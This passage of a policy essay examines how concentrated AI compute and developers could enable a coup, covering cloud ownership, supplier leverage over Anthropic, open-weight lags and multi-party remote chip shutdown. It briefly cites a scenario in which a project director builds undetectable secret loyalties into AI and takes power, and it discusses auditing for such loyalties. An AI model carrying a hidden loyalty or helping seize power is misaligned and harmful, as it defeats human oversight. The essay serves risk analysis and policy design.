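But OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

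The largest data centres are also mostly in the United States, where the president could send officials or soldiers to them. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large sites in operation or under construction in July 2026. They represented about 27% of deployed AI compute, and only three of the top 60 were in China. In September, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in operation, at an estimated 946 megawatts.

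### How five could become one

The number of leading developers may soon fall. According to a chart published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He expects them to be getting half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, with chips that do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

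Few companies can keep up with the rising cost of developing frontier models. Epoch AI's Josh You shows in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Davidson and colleagues compare advanced AI to a natural monopoly, because developing a model is extremely expensive but serving another customer costs little. Companies that run out of money may sell themselves to stronger ones. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant companies absorb their competitors unless regulators act first.

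A government might also merge the companies' work into a single project. Davidson and colleagues imagine the United States doing this in 2030 and giving one director very broad authority. He builds secret loyalties into the project's AI, and no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect them. Eventually, his robots surround the White House.

Automated research could leave one company far ahead without any merger. If its research moved twice as fast as its competitors', after a year its lead would have grown by 12 months of their progress. It could then use that lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. Competition pushes each company to automate research, even though this is the development most likely to end competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its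 rivals if it fails.

### Why a three-month lag may not stay small

Anyone outside these companies can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. A company or a president can't withdraw copies that others already have. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. That lag is more worrying for coups because a plotter might hack military systems.

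A lag of the same length leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. At twice the earlier pace, which METR estimated for Anthropic, three months brings as much progress as six months used to. Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months is nine times the usual pace, so a three-month lag would equal 27 months of ordinary progress. A hospital or newspaper defending itself with the older model might have little chance against an attacker using the newer one.

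Open-weight developers would also use AI to speed up their research, which could shorten their lag behind the leading company. But that company can use its best research model for months before anyone outside sees it, so its competitors might speed up too late. Comparisons of public models don't include this head start.

Compute matters as much as the model. A university with 1,000 H100 chips could run an excellent open-weight model and still have less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2025. To counter a coup plotter, ordinary institutions would need to rent far more chips quickly, perhaps from a public reserve that the president couldn't close alone.

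### What a supplier could refuse Anthropic

Amazon and Google can't vote for Anthropic's directors, but they own many of the computers that run Claude. The owner of a data centre can physically switch it off in minutes. The contract may not allow this, but it is hard to tell because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published, as Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

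A big cloud company that cut Anthropic off over a mistaken suspicion might lose one of its largest customers and have to pay damages. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It can leave any of the three if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

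SpaceX has a clearer right to stop supplying Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's compute, and either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Elon Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this condition wasn't in the press release, and it's unclear whether any contract contains it. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

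Losing SpaceX as a supplier would hurt Anthropic. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill on short-term capacity from a provider it didn't name. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX received about $5 billion from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Short-term capacity costs more, so it probably made up less than half of Anthropic's total capacity. A plotter could move his most important work to the other suppliers during the 90 days.

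Suppliers that also provide finance can apply financial pressure, but less forcefully. Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in loans to cover the rent on its chips. New loans carry 9% interest normally and 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". According to Zinner, Google had another $10 billion to provide, subject to conditions, after the stock market listing. Zinner found no evidence of suppliers using such rights to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic had just raised about $117 billion, so it could manage without Google's money for some time.

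Cloud companies have sometimes acted in much less than 90 days. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended service to the social network Parler, whose violent posts were public, little more than a day after giving notice. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services that an Israeli military unit was using, seven weeks after *The Guardian* reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. A secret loyalty would be harder to discover than the posts or the recordings, because a supplier can see how many chips a customer uses without knowing what it trains a model to do.

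SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic but also develops competing models. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the short lease lets SpaceX take the compute back for its own training. If the leaders of SpaceX or Google were plotting a coup, they could weaken a competitor by cutting off its supply of chips. It would be safer for suppliers to agree in advance on independent auditors, and to let any supplier suspend service within a day, without penalty, if those auditors found a secret loyalty.

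### Several keys to switch off the chips

Bostrom suggests, in a single sentence, that several parties could together disable critical AI hardware remotely. He presents this as a last resort for foreign governments if the United States broke its promises to investors. The same arrangement could in principle stop a coup.

In such a system, each of *m* parties holds a secret digital key, and the chips obey a shutdown order only if at least *n* of them sign it. Suppose there are five parties. In a real coup, each has an 80% chance of signing. At other times, each has a 20% chance of joining an improper shutdown, perhaps because a plotter has bribed it. If their decisions are independent, the chances are:

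| Signatures needed | Chance of stopping a real coup | Chance of an improper shutdown |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 5 | More than 99.9% | 67% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Letting any three of five parties order the chips to stop looks like a good compromise, but a plotter who controls the data centre could disconnect it so that the order never arrives. The chips could instead stop unless they received fresh permission every few days. Then disconnecting them wouldn't help the plotter, but a network failure could stop chips that hospitals and power companies rely on. Engineers would also have to prevent an owner with physical possession of the chips from removing the lock, and hackers from stealing the keys.

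Existing chips would have to be modified or replaced. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip had the lock, unlocked chips would provide about 40% of total computing power after one year and 16% after two. But the number of unlocked chips would not fall, so a plotter could still assemble a large unlocked data centre.

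The politics may be harder. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. The United States probably wouldn't let foreign governments switch off chips that its armed forces used, and other countries would have little reason to trust a system if Americans held all the keys. On the government route, a president could order the American keyholders not to sign. Congress, a court and several state governments might be better keyholders than five federal agencies, though they would probably take longer to agree.

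### The case for fewer developers

Bostrom recognises that a company with close competitors has less freedom to slow down for safety tests. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow its most advanced work alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Fewer developers would also mean fewer sets of models to protect from thieves. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of a serious theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%.

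These are strong reasons to limit how many organisations develop the most dangerous capabilities, but they don't justify having only one. A single developer might still race against a foreign country, and one theft or one disloyal director could compromise the whole project. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a centralised project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. Hadshar prefers an international body that hires several competing developers. It could give them all the same safety tests, which would reduce the advantage of rushing.

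The companies may also be less independent than they look. The same large funds own shares in most of the listed companies. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and its customers OpenAI and Anthropic, so pressure on Amazon could affect both. The analyst Nick Patience says that having several suppliers protects Anthropic but gives the big cloud companies considerable say over its costs. Many competing chip designers depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC. A TSMC affiliate also bought shares in Anthropic's private sale.

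Regulators could test a company's independence by asking whether it could keep its models running for six months if any one supplier or investor turned against it. Two developers that couldn't keep their models running if Amazon cut them off shouldn't count as two separate suppliers of military AI.
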